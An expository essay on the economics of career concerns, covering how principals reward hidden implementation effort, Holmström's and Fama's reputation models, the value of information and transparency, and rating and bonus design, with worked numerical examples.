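# Career Concerns and the Effort to Carry Out a Decision

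## Hidden effort, reputation and what a principal can reward

Governments and firms often ask one person both to choose a course of action and to carry it out. A local official in China, for example, may decide whether to bring in a reform that another region has tried, and then has to find the money, train the staff and deal with whatever goes wrong. The official's superiors can easily see whether the reform went ahead, but it is much harder for them to see how much work the official put into it. They reward officials mainly through promotion, so they have to decide whether to base it on the decision to reform, the success of the reform, or the work itself.

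Officials respond to what a principal can reward. *Motivating Careerists* (Liu 2020) describes "face innovation", the practice of Chinese local officials who launch reforms mainly to look progressive and then do little to make them last. Liu also gives a British example. After Boris Johnson made Dominic Cummings a senior adviser in 2019, civil servants who doubted the case for Brexit came under pressure both to agree to Brexit and to deliver it, and many became discouraged. The evidence for the British case is a handful of press reports, which show that some civil servants were unhappy but don't measure how much the work suffered.

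### Principals, agents and moral hazard

In economics, the principal delegates a task and evaluates it, and the agent chooses and acts. Examples are voters and politicians, boards and chief executives, and a ministry and its local offices. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, sets two conditions for calling an agent accountable to a principal. Both must understand that the agent has a duty to act in some way on the principal's behalf, and the principal must have the power to reward or punish the agent for its performance.

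The agent makes a policy choice, for example to reform or to keep the status quo, and exerts implementation effort, written e, to raise the chance that the chosen policy succeeds. The agent bears the cost of this effort, and the principal cannot observe it or write it into a contract. This is a problem of moral hazard, as in insurance, where a driver with full cover has less reason to drive carefully and the insurer cannot watch the driving. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word "effort" literally. It stands for any service that the agent finds privately costly to provide, whether the agent is a doctor, a lawyer or the head of a company.

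Agents also differ in whether they want the same policy results as the principal. Those who do are called congruent, and the rest noncongruent. In Liu's version, a congruent official, like the principal, prefers a successful reform to the status quo and the status quo to a failed reform. A noncongruent official prefers the status quo even to a successful reform. The principal cannot directly observe which type an official is, so a reputation for congruence is worth having.

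Career concerns are the incentives an agent has because conduct today shapes what others believe about the agent, and so affects future pay, promotion or retention. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, treat them as an implicit incentive that adds to the explicit incentive in a pay contract. Effort depends on the total, so contracts should reward performance most strongly for workers close to retirement, who have little career left to protect. Many public officials instead have a fixed salary and a strong interest in the next post, so their careers have to supply nearly all of the incentive.

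### Three rules for the reward

A decision-based rule rewards the agent for the policy chosen, regardless of the outcome. To apply it, the principal needs to observe only the choice, which is called decision-only observation. The choice is usually easy to observe, since a government can hardly hide a major reform.

An outcome-based rule rewards the agent only if the policy succeeds. It requires outcome observation, meaning that the principal sees the agent's choice and sees its result before having to decide on the agent's career. In practice, the result often comes too late. Chinese local officials usually stay in a post for less than three years, as Liu notes, so they frequently move on before the full effects of their reforms appear.

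An effort-based rule rewards implementation effort that the principal observes, perhaps through inspectors, midterm reviews or regular reports. Under full observation, the principal sees the choice, the effort and the result.

A short calculation shows how differently these rules work on an official who cares only about keeping a post worth R. Suppose that the official has already chosen a policy, and that it succeeds with probability e, a number between 0 and 1. Effort costs the official e²/λ. Because of the square, each further bit of effort costs more than the last, and a larger λ means that effort is cheaper. (This is a stripped-down version of Liu's model, in which the official may also care about the policy and has to choose it.)

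Under a decision-based rule the official keeps the post whatever happens, and ends up with

R − e²/λ.

Effort appears only as a cost, so the official's best choice is e = 0. Making the post more attractive doesn't change this, because the official gets the post at any level of effort.

Under an outcome-based rule the official keeps the post only with probability e, and can expect

eR − e²/λ.

More effort now raises the expected reward at the rate R and the cost at the rate 2e/λ. The official raises effort until the two rates are equal, at e = λR/2. With λ = 0.25 and R = 5, effort is 0.625, which is also the probability that the policy succeeds. The official's expected reward is then about 3.1, and the effort costs about 1.6.

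Under an effort-based rule, the principal sets a standard and keeps the official only if effort reaches it. Effort beyond the standard earns nothing extra and effort below it loses the post, so the official either meets the standard exactly or makes no effort. Meeting it is worthwhile if its cost is no more than R, which requires a standard no higher than √(λR). With the same numbers, the principal could require e = 1, which costs the official 4 for a post worth 5. In theory, rewarding effort can therefore do much better than rewarding the result, but the principal has to be able to observe effort, set the standard beforehand and keep to it.

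Field evidence suggests that pay for results raises output where output is easy to count. Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 5*, cites Edward Lazear's study of a large auto-glass installer that moved from fixed salaries to piece rates. Productivity rose by 35% and average wages by 12%. However, part of the gain may have come from a change in who worked there, and fitting windscreens is much simpler than running a reform.

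### Noise and bad choices

The official in the example fails three times in eight despite making all the effort that the rule makes worthwhile. Real results are noisier. Suppose that luck settles the result in two cases out of five, with even odds, and that effort matters only in the other three. The same calculation then gives an effort of 0.375 instead of 0.625. An employer who pays in money could make up the difference with a larger bonus, but a ministry with only one post to offer often cannot.

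Noise does further harm when the agent dislikes risk, because a reward that depends on results also makes the agent's income depend on luck. Holmström's lecture gives the standard formula for a simple case. The agent produces output equal to effort plus a random error with variance σ², and receives a fixed wage plus a share α of the output. The best share is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures the agent's dislike of risk and c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If r and c″ both equal 1, an error variance of 1 calls for a share of one half, and a variance of 4 brings it down to one fifth. The principal accepts less effort in order to spare the agent some of the risk, since an agent who carries more risk will want more pay for it.

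The measure of success may also be poor. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to its customers. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees resigned or lost their jobs. Partly for reasons like this, firms use pay for performance sparingly and keep most employees on fixed pay.

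The calculation took the policy choice as given. But if a reform doesn't suit local conditions, hard work on it may achieve nothing, and the principal would prefer that the official had left it alone. A decision-based rule is especially bad here because an official who gains promotion by reforming will reform whether or not the reform is any good. Choosing what looks good to the evaluator against one's own information is called pandering, and it is studied in a separate literature.

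### Contracts and credible rules

So far the principal has followed whichever rule was in force. A written contract can guarantee this, because the two sides agree in advance what the agent will receive in each case and a court can enforce the agreement. But a contract can depend only on things that a court could check. A superior may know that an official neglected a project and still be unable to prove it.

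A career reward usually has no such backing. The principal decides on promotion or reappointment after the effort has been made, and is free to do whatever then seems best. By then, the principal cares about who will do the job well from now on. A reward rule is credible if the principal will still want to follow it at that point, which depends on what the principal has come to believe about the agent.

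Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise such a belief. It starts with how common each kind of agent is, then weights each kind by how often it would produce what the principal has just seen. For example, if half of all officials are congruent, and congruent officials succeed 75% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time, a success raises the probability that an official is congruent from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to about 33%.

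Suppose any replacement would come from the same pool, with a 50% chance of being congruent. A principal who wants congruent officials will then keep those who succeed and replace those who fail, even without a contract. This rule is credible because congruent officials succeed more often, so success raises the probability that an official is congruent. If both kinds succeeded equally often, the principal would learn nothing from the result about whom to keep.

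Now suppose that the principal can also observe the work, and sees an official make an effort that only a congruent official would make, but the reform fails through bad luck. The principal still has good reason to think the official is congruent, while a replacement might not be, so the principal keeps the official. The threat to punish failure is therefore not credible, and an official who foresees this has no career reason to care about the result. This is the central problem in Liu's model. A binding contract would remove it, because the penalty for failure would apply whatever the principal believed about the official.

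Some principals keep their word without a contract because they have their own reputation to protect. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, remarks in a footnote that firms judge employees on information that their employment contracts rarely mention. A firm that abused this freedom would find it harder to hire, so it has a reason to judge employees fairly. The argument seems weaker for a minister who expects to leave office within a year or two.

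### What more information is worth

The main result of Holmström's 1979 paper concerns a principal who can commit to a contract. The principal already sees an outcome x, which depends on the agent's effort a and on luck, and could also make use of a second signal y, such as a supervisor's report. The paper calls y valuable if a contract that uses it can make both sides strictly better off. It proves that y is valuable if and only if it is informative, meaning that it adds something about the agent's effort to what x already reveals. In symbols, y is uninformative when the joint probability density of x and y can be split as

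f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

so that effort appears only in a term without y.

In one of the paper's examples, a repairman's care determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine may also stop because of a part he cannot control. If the firm can find out which part failed, it should pay him more when that part was at fault. In accident insurance, the size of the damage adds no information about the driver's care if careful driving makes accidents rarer but does not affect how bad they are. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

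Even a very noisy signal can be valuable if it costs nothing to collect and use, because the contract can give it a weight so small that the gain in incentives outweighs the risk it adds for the agent. Casual supervision therefore has some value, but the theorem doesn't establish how much, and a real principal would have to compare that value with the cost.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, summarizes the result as more information about the agent being "never detrimental" to the principal. This is because a principal who can commit can always write a contract that ignores the information.

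The proof uses the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent cannot gain by changing effort slightly. Acemoglu calls this a very strong assumption that often fails. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition for a signal to be valuable that also allows for large changes in effort.

In the contract model behind the theorem, the principal can work out how hard the agent will try, since the contract was designed to bring about exactly that effort. Holmström points out that the best contract still pays the agent as though the principal were inferring effort from the results. With a career reward, the principal really does make an inference, learning from the results what kind of agent this is and then acting on it.

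A principal in that position cannot promise to ignore what they have learned, and Prat looks for the exceptions to Holmström's result in these settings, where full contracts are not feasible. More information can affect sorting, which means learning which agents are good, and discipline, which means making agents behave well. It can help one and hurt the other. Prat lists three earlier models in which closer observation makes good agents easier to identify but leads agents to work less. In one of them, Holmström's own model of career concerns, the agent works hard to prove a talent that employers are still unsure of, and gains less from working hard when employers already know that talent more precisely.

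## A manager whose reward is the next wage

Holmström built his model of career concerns to check a claim Fama had made two years earlier in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980). In a large company, managers make the decisions while shareholders bear the risk. Fama argued that the labour market can discipline such managers even if no contract ties their pay to results.

Shareholders usually spread their money over many firms, so they have little reason to watch any one of them closely. A manager has only one career, and employers treat how a manager's past firms performed as information about talent. Fama compares the manager to the coach of a sports team, whose wage this season may not depend on the team's results but whose later wages will. A firm that ignores performance when it sets pay will also lose managers, and the best will leave first.

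An owner who runs the firm alone pays for any slacking out of the profits. A hired manager still draws the agreed salary, and bears the full loss only if later wages fall by as much as the slacking cost the firm. Fama calls this "full ex post settling up" and gives three conditions that together ensure it. Employers must be unsure of the manager's talent and tastes, which change over time, and so have to judge both from performance. They must use that information rationally. And the change in future wages must be large enough to cancel the gain from slacking. Fama admits that this last condition comes close to assuming the result.

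He therefore works through an example. The manager's measured contribution each year is an expected value plus random noise, and the expected value moves up or down by a random step every year. Employers pay the manager their best estimate of the expected value, based on past years. This estimate gives last year's contribution a weight of 1 − φ, the year before a weight of φ(1 − φ), the year before that φ²(1 − φ), and so on, where φ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurements are noisier. The weights add up to one. If φ is 0.5, a manager whose slacking costs the firm 100 will lose 50 from next year's wage, 25 from the wage after that, then 12.5, and so on until the whole 100 has been paid back. If the interest rate is zero, the manager gains nothing from the delay and is no better off for having broken the agreement.

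But retirement can cut this recovery short. If φ is 0.9 and the manager retires after five more years, the lower wages recover only 41 of the 100. Wages can also react too strongly. Fama remarks that a good article may raise a young economist's market value by more than the article is worth to any publisher.

### Why the manager works although nobody is fooled

Fama did not model how a manager decides how hard to work. Holmström did so in a paper that he circulated in 1982 and published in a journal in 1999. In its simplest version, output in year t is

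y_t = θ + a_t + ε_t,

where θ is the manager's talent, a_t is effort and ε_t is luck. Nobody knows θ, not even the manager, and everyone starts with the same belief about it. Employers see output but not effort. They cannot make pay depend on the current year's output, so they pay in advance, and competition between them drives the wage up to expected output:

w_t = (expected talent, given past output) + (expected effort).

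A manager who worked for only one year would have no reason to make any effort. The same would be true over many years if employers already knew the manager's talent, because they would then learn nothing from output that could change a later wage.

Suppose that employers expect talent to contribute 10 units a year and effort to contribute 2, and that talent varies between managers as much as luck varies from year to year. A manager makes the expected effort and produces 13 units. Employers subtract the 2 units they expected from effort, which leaves 11, one more than they expected from talent. The extra unit could just as well reflect luck as talent, so they attribute half of it to talent and raise their estimate to 10.5, which raises the manager's wage next year.

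Employers can subtract the right amount without seeing the effort. They know how much managers dislike effort and what a reputation is worth, so they can work out how hard a manager in this position will try, and the manager doesn't fool them. If the same manager, with the same luck, had made no effort and produced 11 units, employers would still have subtracted 2 and lowered their estimate of talent to 9.5. Slacking would reduce next year's wage by one unit and lead to further losses in later years. Holmström compares the manager's position to a rat race, in which working hard brings no advantage because employers expect it, but working less does damage. In his lectures, Acemoglu calls models of this kind by their usual name, "signal jamming".

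This reward is based on results, and the rule for paying it is credible, in the sense used for officials, without any promise. Employers pay for past success because it leads them to expect more output in future, and a firm that refused would lose the manager to a competitor.

The incentive weakens as employers learn. In the example, they give the first year's output a weight of one half when they set the next wage. After two years, each year's output counts for a third, and after nine years for a tenth. Suppose that a unit of pay next year is worth 0.9 of a unit today and that the career is very long. One more unit of output in the first year then raises the manager's later wages by a total of about 1.56 units, measured at today's value. The gain falls to 0.53 in the tenth year, 0.32 in the twentieth, and eventually almost nothing. Effort would be efficient if the gain were 1 in every year,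 since each unit of effort produces one unit of output. This manager therefore works too hard for the first three years and too little after that.

Holmström found some support for the early part of this pattern in a 1981 study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham, who compared the productivity of age groups within the same kinds of job. Younger workers seemed more productive, although he did not find the evidence overwhelming. Even a clear difference would not prove that reputation caused it.

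### Talent that keeps changing

The incentive lasts longer if there is always something new to learn. Holmström next supposes that talent shifts by a random amount each year, as the manager's contribution does in Fama's example. After a while the employers' learning settles into a steady pattern. They give the latest output a weight of 1 − μ, and the weight of any older output shrinks by the factor μ each year. One more unit of output today therefore adds 1 − μ to the next wage, μ(1 − μ) to the one after, and so on. If the manager values each year's pay at β times that of the year before, these gains add up to the formula for steady effort,

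g′(a) = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ),

where g′(a) is the cost of the last unit of effort. The weight depends on a single ratio r, which is the variance of the yearly shocks to talent divided by the variance of the noise in output:

μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r).

If β equals 1, the right-hand side of the effort formula is also 1, and effort is efficient. This confirms Fama's conclusion for a manager who is perfectly patient and indifferent to risk. Holmström points out that the result is abrupt, since with β at exactly 1, even tiny shocks to talent are enough for full effort, but with no shocks effort declines to zero.

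A less patient manager puts in less than the efficient effort, and the shortfall depends on the noise. When β = 0.9 and talent shocks have the same variance as the noise (r = 1), μ is about 0.38 and the manager has about 0.85 of the efficient marginal incentive. If the noise has a hundred times the variance of the talent shocks (r = 0.01), μ is about 0.90 and the incentive drops to about 0.46 of the efficient level. Employers still give the manager full credit for good work in the second case, but they spread it over so many years that discounting removes more than half of its value. With β = 0.99, the same noisy job would provide about 0.90 of the efficient incentive. Reputation therefore works badly as a reward where results are noisy and people don't expect to stay long.

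The efficient result also depends on output being the sum of talent, effort and luck. Firms often give their biggest jobs to the people they think most able, so a small rise in reputation can bring a large rise in pay, and managers may then work more than their output justifies. In Holmström's extreme case, a student works for good grades that have no productive value. Where effort multiplies talent, managers with a high reputation tend to work too much and those with a low reputation too little. A manager who dislikes risk gets no protection from it, since bad luck lowers later wages just as low talent does. Holmström concluded that reputation alone produces efficient effort only under quite restrictive conditions. Economists have since tested his model in the laboratory and studied how career concerns distort the choice of projects.

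### What employers get to see

In Holmström's model, less noise always means more effort. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) found in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* that better information does not always increase effort.

They start from a formula that covers any kind of performance measure. Let f be the probability density of a particular result, given the agent's effort a, and let f_a be the rate at which f rises with effort. The ratio f_a/f is positive for results that extra effort makes more likely and negative for results that it makes less likely. In equilibrium,

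cov(θ, f_a/f) = c′(a),

so the marginal cost of effort equals the covariance between talent and this ratio. The reasoning is short. Extra effort shifts probability towards some results and away from others, and the agent's reward for each result is the talent that employers infer from it. Effort pays if the results that it makes more likely are also those that employers read as signs of talent.

With normally distributed talent and noise that simply add up, the covariance is

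σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²),

the variance of talent as a share of the total. It is one half if the two variances are equal, as in the example of the manager who produced 13 units. It falls to one fifth if the noise variance is four times as large.

The same expression shows how a second source of information can do harm. Suppose that employers also see an aptitude test, which effort on the job cannot affect, and that it cuts the variance of their beliefs about talent to a third of its former value. The incentive falls from one half to one quarter, because employers now learn less from output. A principal could leave the test out of a binding contract, but employers who compete for the manager will use whatever they know. Information about luck has the opposite effect. If, without the test, employers learn enough about business conditions to halve the noise variance, the incentive rises from one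 half to two thirds.

Dewatripont and colleagues also describe a machine operator whose output employers cannot measure, though they can inspect the machine afterwards. Talented operators leave it in better condition, but hard use wears it out. An operator who wants to look talented will use it less, so the inspection reduces effort. Their general rule is that an extra signal strengthens the incentive to work if effort moves the signal in the direction that employers take as a sign of talent, given what they already know, and weakens the incentive if effort moves the signal the other way.

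Deliberately vague information can even be better than exact information. In one example, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability. Effort adds one point to the grade and lowers the student's payoff by, say, 0.5. If employers see the exact grade, the extra point improves their opinion at only one of the three talent levels, by 1. The expected gain is at most a third, so the student doesn't work.

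Suppose that employers learn only whether the student passed, and that a pass requires a grade of at least 1. If employers expected students not to work, those with talent 1 or 5 would pass, and employers would credit each of them with the average of 3. Working would guarantee a pass and raise a student's average reward from 2 to 3. This gain exceeds the cost of effort, so students would work. If employers expect students to work, everyone passes and a pass is worth 2. A student who stops working then fails one time in three and loses two thirds on average, which is more than effort costs, so working is the only equilibrium.

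The example relies on a wide gap between middling and brilliant students, which lets the weaker students gain by being mistaken for the stronger ones. When talent and noise are normally distributed, exact grades give the stronger incentive.

Promotion is often a pass or fail decision of this sort. In *Performance Feedback with Career Concerns*, Hansen studies an employer who promotes a worker after two periods if the worker's estimated talent exceeds a threshold. In the second period, the worker tries hardest when the decision could go either way and makes little effort when promotion is nearly certain or nearly out of reach. Telling workers how they did in the first period therefore raises the later effort of some and lowers that of others. If the disutility of effort is quadratic, these changes cancel out on average, but the workers' total disutility rises because their effort becomes more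 uneven.

Feedback also affects first-period effort. The worker wants the employer to expect little effort in the second period, because the employer will then attribute good results to talent. For a worker already above the threshold, better first-period results make promotion look safer and lower the effort the employer expects, so the prospect of good news encourages early work. For a worker below it, better results make the promotion decision closer and raise expected effort, which discourages early work. In Hansen's model, the best policy reveals first-period results only when they fall in a middle range just above the threshold. The employer must be able to commit to this policy rather than tell each worker whatever would make them work hardest.

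All the calculations so far have a single equilibrium because effort does not affect how much output reveals about talent. Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, identifies this relation as a key condition for predicting whether more precise information strengthens incentives. If effort multiplies talent, output reveals talent only when the manager works, since a talented manager who does nothing produces no more than an untalented one. When employers expect no work, they learn nothing from output and do not reward it, so the manager has no reason to work. When they expect work, they treat output as a sign of talent, and the manager works to raise the next wage. Either expectation can therefore prove correct, and Dewatripont and colleagues note that such cases may have several equilibria.

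### Adding a pay contract

Holmström left out contracts to study the effect of reputation alone. Gibbons and Murphy added them, keeping his assumption that talent and effort are added together in output. If the manager in the earlier example retired after thirty years, the career incentive without any contract would be about 0.50 in the tenth year, 0.13 in the twenty-fifth and zero in the last. Because of this decline, they expect contracts to reward performance most strongly near retirement.

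Chief executives are a natural test because their pay is public and the stock market provides a regular measure of how their firms are doing. Gibbons and Murphy found, as predicted, that chief executives' pay followed stock-market performance more closely when they were near retirement. In a survey of research on executive pay, Rosen also concluded that the evidence supported pay depending more on current performance as a career goes on. The link to stock returns was modest, however. He put the elasticity of top executives' pay with respect to stock returns near 0.1, so a return 10% higher went with pay about 1% higher. For accounting rates of return, the elasticity was near 1.0.

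The finding agrees with the theory, but it is about how firms pay, not how hard anyone works. A board might also tie an older executive's pay more closely to the share price for other reasons, such as a worry that someone about to leave will neglect the future. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, the same two economists expected existing pay plans to make chief executives cut long-term investment in their last years in office, but found that spending on research and development and on advertising tended to be highest in those years (Murphy and Gibbons, 1992).

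In *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, Gan and Li (2026) return to the possibility of several equilibria and ask what a firm should do about it. In their model, a worker either works or shirks on a project that succeeds or fails, and receives a bonus for success. Other employers see the result and pay the worker according to the talent they infer from it. The firm wants to guarantee effort at the lowest cost, whatever these employers expect.

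One of their examples has two equally common kinds of worker. Both succeed 10% of the time if they shirk. If they work, the more able succeed 80% of the time and the less able 40%. Working raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on average and costs the worker 0.5. The worker's future pay equals the probability employers assign to the worker being highly able.

If employers expect work, a success raises this probability to two thirds and a failure lowers it to one quarter, so success is worth 5/12 to the worker's career. A bonus of 7/12 brings the total value of success to 1, and half of that just covers the cost of working. If employers expect shirking, both kinds of worker succeed equally often, so success shows nothing about ability and has no career value. The expected gain from working is then only about 0.29, all of it from the bonus, and the worker shirks as expected.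 Since a bonus of 7/12 is enough only if employers expect work, a firm that pays everyone the same bonus has to offer just over 1 to be safe.

Paying workers different bonuses is cheaper than paying them all the same one. Suppose the firm promises half its workers slightly more than 1, which makes them work whatever anyone believes. Other employers know this policy but not which bonus a particular worker has, so they must expect at least half of the workers to be working. Success then has a career value of at least 0.22, so a bonus slightly above 0.78 is enough to make the other half work. The average bonus falls from 1 to about 0.89. The firm can reduce it further by dividing workers into more groups, because each group that is certain to work raises the career value of success for the next. In the limit, bonuses are spread over the whole range from 7/12 to 1 and average about 0.78.

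Gan and Li prove that the cheapest safe policy spreads bonuses in this way whenever success would help a worker's career more if employers expected full effort than if they held some other expectation. In a simple version of the model, where pay rises in proportion to employers' beliefs and talent makes no difference to those who shirk, this happens exactly when the workers whose effort achieves the most are also the ones the labour market values most. The problem could not arise in the models of Holmström or of Gibbons and Murphy, because effort in those models does not affect how informative output is.

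The spread also widens as careers become more important relative to bonuses. This would help explain why people with the same qualifications in the same job often earn different amounts. Gan and Li connect it to studies which find that more productive workers increasingly sort into better-paying firms as pay inequality rises. Those studies were not designed to test this mechanism, though, and their findings have other explanations. The theory also relies on the strong assumption that outside employers know the firm's overall distribution of bonuses but not each person's bonus.

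That ignorance is essential, because if other employers could see each worker's bonus, a generous offer to one person would not improve the reputation of the rest, and the firm would have to pay everyone the safe bonus of 1. Gan and Li note that 22 American states have banned employers from asking about past pay since 2017, largely to narrow pay gaps between groups such as men and women. Their model suggests that such bans could widen pay differences within each group.

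### Rating several people at once

Employers can learn about a manager from colleagues' results. If a firm recruits and trains its staff in the same way, strong results from the rest of a manager's cohort suggest that the manager is talented too. Yildirim (2026) extends Holmström's model to this case in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* and asks how a firm should turn everyone's output into individual ratings. The firm chooses the rating rule in advance and keeps to it. Each agent's prospective employers see that agent's rating and pay according to the talent they infer from it.

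Colleagues' output affects an agent's incentive in two conflicting ways. It raises employers' opinion of the agent's talent, but it also makes the agent's own good result look less like a sign of effort, since talent now explains more of it. Yildirim shows that publishing everything therefore draws out less effort than a rating based only on the agent's own output. Agents can partly rely on each other's good results, a problem he calls reputational free-riding.

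The best rating usually makes some use of colleagues' output. If talent and noise are normally distributed and each agent's luck is independent, an agent's rating should rise with colleagues' output when noise varies more than talent, because the agent's own output is then a poor guide to talent, and fall with it when talent varies more. Shared luck, such as a good year for the whole industry, strengthens the case for comparing colleagues with one another.

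Suppose two agents' talents have a correlation of 0.9, and the noise in their outputs is independent, with four times the variance of talent. On a scale where 1 is efficient, Yildirim's formulas give a marginal incentive of about 0.17 if employers see both outputs, 0.20 if they see only the agent's own, and 0.21 under the best rating. With a talent correlation of 0.5, the first figure rises to 0.19 and the last falls to 0.20. Having colleagues with more similar talent therefore weakens effort under full disclosure but strengthens it under the best rating. The advantage of a well-designed rating also grows as the firm adds colleagues whose results are informative.

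These figures assume that employers see only their own candidate's rating. If all ratings are public, employers will combine them, and the firm can no longer fit each rating to one agent's incentives. Effort is then never higher than with confidential ratings. In the example, if the two agents also have the same effort costs, the best policy with public ratings is to disclose everything, which brings the incentive back to 0.17. The firm prefers confidential ratings, but the agents prefer public ones because they do less work for the same average wage. The average wage is the same under either system because employers' estimates of talent are right on average.

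Yildirim reports that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from ranking employees against each other by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened such comparisons since 2022. The model could explain why firms choose differently, but these cases do not show whether any firm chose the rule that gets the most effort from its own staff.

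## An adviser judged by the decision and not by its result

Holmström's manager can look more talented by working harder, but an adviser whose only task is to choose cannot. The principal wants the adviser to use private information in making the choice. The adviser's concern for reputation can distort that choice, depending on what the principal sees.

### When it helps to hide the choice

Prat's numerical example can be told as a story about a fund manager who decides whether to buy shares in a company or stay out. Buying is right half the time, and half of all managers are able. An able manager always gets a favourable signal about a good company, but is equally likely to get a favourable or an unfavourable signal about a bad one. Other managers are equally likely to get either signal, whether the company is good or bad. Managers don't know which kind they are, and care only about how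 likely investors think it is that they are able.

A manager who follows the signal is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one who ignores it. The signal is also evidence of the manager's ability. Able managers get a favourable signal 75% of the time and the others 50%, so a manager with a favourable signal has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one with an unfavourable signal. Every manager therefore wants investors to think the signal was favourable.

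Suppose that investors see both the decision and how the company turns out, and expect managers to follow their signals. They give a manager who bought into a good company a two-thirds chance of being able. They conclude that a manager who stayed out of a good company is not able, because an able one would have recognised it. If the company is bad, they put the probability at one half whether or not the manager bought. Buying is therefore better for a manager's reputation if the company is good and no worse if it is bad. Even a manager with an unfavourable signal buys, because the expected reputation is 5/9 from buying and 1/3 from staying out. When all managers ignore their signals, investors learn nothing about them and get the right decision only half the time.

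Now suppose that investors see only whether the decision was right, and not what it was. If it was right, the probability that the manager is able rises to 60%, and if it was wrong, the probability falls to 33%. The manager can look able only by being right, and so follows the signal. Hiding the choice therefore improves both discipline, because investors get better decisions, and sorting, because they learn something about the manager.

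The example is extreme because ability helps only with good companies. For the general case, let q₁ be the probability of a favourable signal when buying is right and q₀ the probability of one when buying is wrong. Add g for an able agent, b for a less able one and a bar for the average over both, and let p be the probability that buying is right. If a favourable signal is the better news about ability, an agent whose choice is visible can be relied on to follow the signal only if

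(q₀b − q₀g) / (q₁g − q₁b) ≥ [p / (1 − p)] · (q̄₀ / q̄₁).

The left side divides the able agent's advantage in spotting bad companies by the advantage in spotting good ones. In the example, the left side is zero and the right side is 2/3. If able managers recognised bad companies at least three times in four, the condition would hold, and investors would do best to look at both the choice and the result. Prat's argument for secrecy applies when one choice is a much stronger sign of ability than the other.

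Even then, secrecy is hard to keep up, because once the manager has decided, investors always gain from finding out what the decision was. It helps them judge the manager's ability. Prat points out that this gain tends to be largest in the cases where investors should have promised not to look, so their promise, like a threat to punish failure, may not be credible.

Prat also considers cases where observers see the decision but not its result. The provisions of a health reform, for example, are public at once, but its effects take years to appear. Suppose that able managers in the example recognise 90% of bad companies. If investors see the result, a manager with an unfavourable signal can expect a reputation of 47% from staying out and 30% from buying, and so stays out. If investors see only the decision, buying gives a reputation of 52%, and the manager buys. Fear of being proved wrong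 makes the manager follow the signal, so revealing decisions is safer when results are easier to observe.

Prat finds some signs of this pattern in practice. More than thirty countries had open-government codes when he wrote, and all of them allowed some secrecy while a decision was under way. He also cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in which American pension funds did worse on shares than mutual funds. Pension fund managers had to explain their strategies to professional clients, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. The comparison fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

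### Looking able and looking loyal

Prat's adviser wants to look able, but an official may instead want to look congruent, that is, to appear to share the public's preferences. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, and Fox (2007), in *Government Transparency and Policymaking*, study this motive, which can lead even a well-informed official to choose the wrong policy.

Suppose half of all officials are congruent, and reform is right half the time. Officials know when reform is right. A congruent official loses 1 from choosing the wrong policy, a noncongruent official loses 3 from any reform, and keeping the post is worth 2 to either type. Voters see the policy but cannot yet tell whether it was right.

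If congruent officials always chose the right policy and noncongruent officials never reformed, a reform would prove that an official was congruent. Keeping the status quo would lower the probability that the official was congruent to one third, and voters would replace the official. A congruent official who knew that reform was a mistake would then do better to reform anyway, because they would lose 1 on the policy but keep a post worth 2. In equilibrium, congruent officials always reform and noncongruent officials never do. Sorting is as good as it could be, because voters can tell the two types apart perfectly, but discipline is poor, because half of the reforms are mistakes. In Prat's example, a visible choice damaged both sorting and discipline.

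Seeing the result helps in this case too. If voters learn in time whether the status quo was right, they have no reason to replace an official who rightly kept it, since both kinds of official would have done so. Congruent officials can then choose the right policy every time. But voters also keep noncongruent officials whenever the status quo is right. Keeping the policy secret would also let congruent officials choose the right policy, but voters would learn nothing about whom to keep. Another solution, suggested by Maskin and Tirole, is to give some decisions to officials who don't have to seek reappointment, such as judges.

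However, *Costly Transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that seeing results can harm the principal when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an engineer's warnings that a dam will fail are right 40% of the time. A missed failure does 100 times as much harm as a needless repair, so the owner wants to hear every warning. But an engineer who gains a reputation by being right will keep quiet, because silence is right 60% of the time. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) makes the related point that voters can be better off not seeing which policy a politician chose, because the politician would behave differently if voters could see it.

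### Taking options away

In these examples the adviser already has the information. Often someone has to collect it first, which takes effort that the principal cannot see. In *Constraining to Motivate*, Liu (2021) asks how to get a careerist official to make that effort. The principal sees only the policy and has to decide before the results appear whether to keep the official.

The official can keep the status quo, make a moderate reform or make a radical one. These policies are at 0, 1 and 3 on a scale, and the loss from a wrong policy is the square of its distance from the right one. The moderate reform is right 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. Congruent officials care about this loss, while noncongruent officials want the lowest-numbered policy available. Keeping the post is worth 2, and any replacement comes from the same pool.

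If all three options are open, both kinds of official choose the moderate reform without studying the problem, as long as the cost of study is above 0.8. The moderate reform is the best guess, and choosing it doesn't put the official's post at risk. An official who chose the status quo would look noncongruent and lose the post, so a careerist won't choose it even when it is right. Study therefore helps a careerist only when it reveals that radical reform is needed, which happens one time in five and saves 4. An official with no career at stake would also keep the status quo when study showed it was right, and so would be willing to study at a cost of up to 1.0.

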